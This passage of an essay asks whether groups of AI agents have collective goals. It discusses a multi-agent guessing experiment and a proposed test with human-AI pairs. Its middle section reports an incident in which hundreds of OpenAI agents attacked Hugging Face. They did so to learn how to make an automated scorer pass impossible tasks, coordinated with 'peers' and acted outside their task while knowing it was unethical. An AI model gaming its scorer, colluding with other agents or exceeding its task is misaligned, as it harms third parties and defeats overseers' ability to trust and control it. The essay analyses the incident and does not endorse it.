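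The prompts affected how the agents coordinated. Personas made the agents differ more consistently, with some tending to guess higher than others, and the third prompt strengthened this effect. The guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error better than chance only under the third prompt, and even then the third agent added almost nothing to the best pair. None of the prompts made the groups significantly more likely to win. Groups that had both synergy and redundancy did better, but neither predicted winning by itself.

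Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, running 100 groups per prompt. Success rates ranged from 5.5 per cent for a small Llama model under the third prompt to 75 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash with personas. Agents running Qwen3, a reasoning model, got stuck trying to work out what the others were doing, until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

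The experiment gives some evidence that a group's behaviour can have structure that we would miss by studying its agents one at a time. But such structure is not enough for agency, since the lamp and the two coins have the maximum possible synergy but no goals. Riedl warns against inferring sophisticated cognition from synergy, which also arises in much simpler systems.

The group also has no goal that its members lack, since every agent's prompt included the instruction, "Your goal is to help your group sum to the mystery number." The winning total is only the sum of the agents' guesses, even if no agent had that number in mind.

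As in the coordination example from Jørgensen and colleagues, the groups did not even pursue their shared goal as a single agent would. One agent that chose the total directly could find any target from 0 to 500 within nine rounds by halving the range each time, since nine such guesses can cover 2⁹ − 1 = 511 possibilities. Only about 23 per cent of the GPT-4.1 groups finished within nine rounds, so a model that treated the ten agents as one rational player would predict most of these games badly.

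### Did the OpenAI agents have a collective purpose?

In July 2026, several hundred OpenAI agents together attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed the agents' behaviour. Their report is the best evidence so far on whether a large group of AI agents can have a purpose of its own.

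According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, many of the agents had impossible tasks and shared the objective of finding a general way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. The attack seems to have served this objective, because the agents hoped to learn from it how the scorer worked. Each of these agents therefore had its own reason to want the group's goal, much as each of the bathers wanted to save the child.

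Some agents went further and risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the others. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes one agent whose reasoning included the line "We should obey collective". It tried to delay but then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail. This agent resembles a worker who goes along with the pay sacrifice, except that all the workers reject the sacrifice, while plenty of other agents wanted the experiment's results. The agents that joined the attack also had reasons of their own. Wijk and colleagues found that these agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but thought it would be broadly useful and were inclined to help their "peers".

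The group was better organised than the bathers. Its agents assigned work to one another, developed signals for claiming a resource or stopping an operation, and passed their findings on to agents that arrived later. They tried several ways to reach their objective, and hundreds switched when a new one looked promising. This is some evidence of purposive flexibility, and of arrangements that could survive a change of members. But coordination sometimes broke down into conflict, and activity fell sharply after many agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the reviewers had identified. A lifeboat crew's drills would have survived such a loss. However, the agents may also have had less reason to continue, because the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer.

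In *The Hermon Moment*, the physicist and philosopher Grinbaum (2026) describes the collective as "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". He calls it "the Board", after the message board the agents used. The Board lasted while individual agents came and went, it contained different roles, and its members treated its demands as reasons to act. Grinbaum describes a loop in which agents create an order that then constrains them as if from outside, and he compares it to queues and markets, which also constrain the people in them.

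But the Board had no stable membership and no unified procedure for making decisions. Grinbaum thinks that people who say it "wanted" or "decided" something are turning thousands of small interactions into a story with a protagonist. His title refers to an ancient Jewish text in which two hundred angels bind themselves together by swearing an oath on Mount Hermon. The agents' records contain no such founding act, though people may come to tell the story as if they did. On this view, OpenAI's phrase "automated agent collective", quoted in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, is a convenient name that does not settle whether the collective was an agent.

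A functionalist could still count the organisation as an agent even though it lacked a single decision procedure, just as an ant colony may count as one without meetings or votes. It matters more whether anything in the organisation kept its aims and judgments coherent when its members' aims conflicted. Grinbaum says that interaction gave the agents new social goals, but he locates these goals in the reasoning of individual agents. The evidence therefore fits a large joint action with the beginnings of an organisation, but does not show a purpose that every member lacked.

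This reading is tentative because the reviewers had only six days at OpenAI and could not read all the records themselves. They relied heavily on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and Wijk told The Indian Express that this analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. The evidence about why the agents joined comes largely from what they wrote, and Grinbaum adds that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its behaviour.

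### An experiment that would test for a pair's own goal

A direct test would compare what each member wants with what the pair does. Researchers could recruit many people, pair each with an AI and have the pairs manage simulated nature reserves. Before working together, each member would decide the same cases alone and answer the separate questions of fact and value behind each decision. The researchers could then identify the cases in which both members would reject a project but the answers each is responsible for in the pair would together support it.

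The researchers would next vary the procedure and the members, one at a time. In the meadow case, for example, the AI thinks the meadow would stay wet but prefers the hay, while the warden prefers a wetland but thinks the meadow would dry out. Three hypotheses about whose goal guides the pair lead to different predictions in this case.

| Change | The warden's goal | The AI's goal | A goal from the divided procedure |
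|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hay | Hay | Wetland |
| Warden now thinks it would stay wet | Wetland | Hay | Wetland |
| AI now prefers a wetland | Hay | Wetland | Wetland |
| Members swap questions | Hay | Hay | Hay |

These choices would show only the pair's judgment. To test for a goal, the researchers would also have to wash away the pair's dams and see whether it found another way to make the wetland. They should let the members refuse or answer dishonestly, since an enforced result would be weak evidence of how real pairs behave. They should also freeze each member in turn while the situation changes, to check that neither is pursuing the wetland alone.

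The researchers should question the members again at the end, because Glickman and Sharot's results suggest that people may drift towards their AI's opinions. A warden who has come to want the wetland now shares the pair's goal.

Finally, the researchers would test how well each proposed goal predicts what the pair does in situations that weren't used to choose that goal. They would have to decide in advance how to translate the members' behaviour into the pair's. A complete description of both members and the procedure should predict at least as well as the pair's goal, since the members and the procedure determine what the pair does. Ascribing a goal to the pair would be useful if it predicted nearly as well without those details, and still did so for pairs whose members held different opinions.

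None of the studies described here does this. Glickman and Sharot measured people's judgments separately and varied the AI, but did not test whether the pair had a goal. Riedl varied the prompts but gave every agent the group's goal from the start. Wijk and colleagues examined an incident after it happened, so they could not change one agent or one rule and see what the rest would do.
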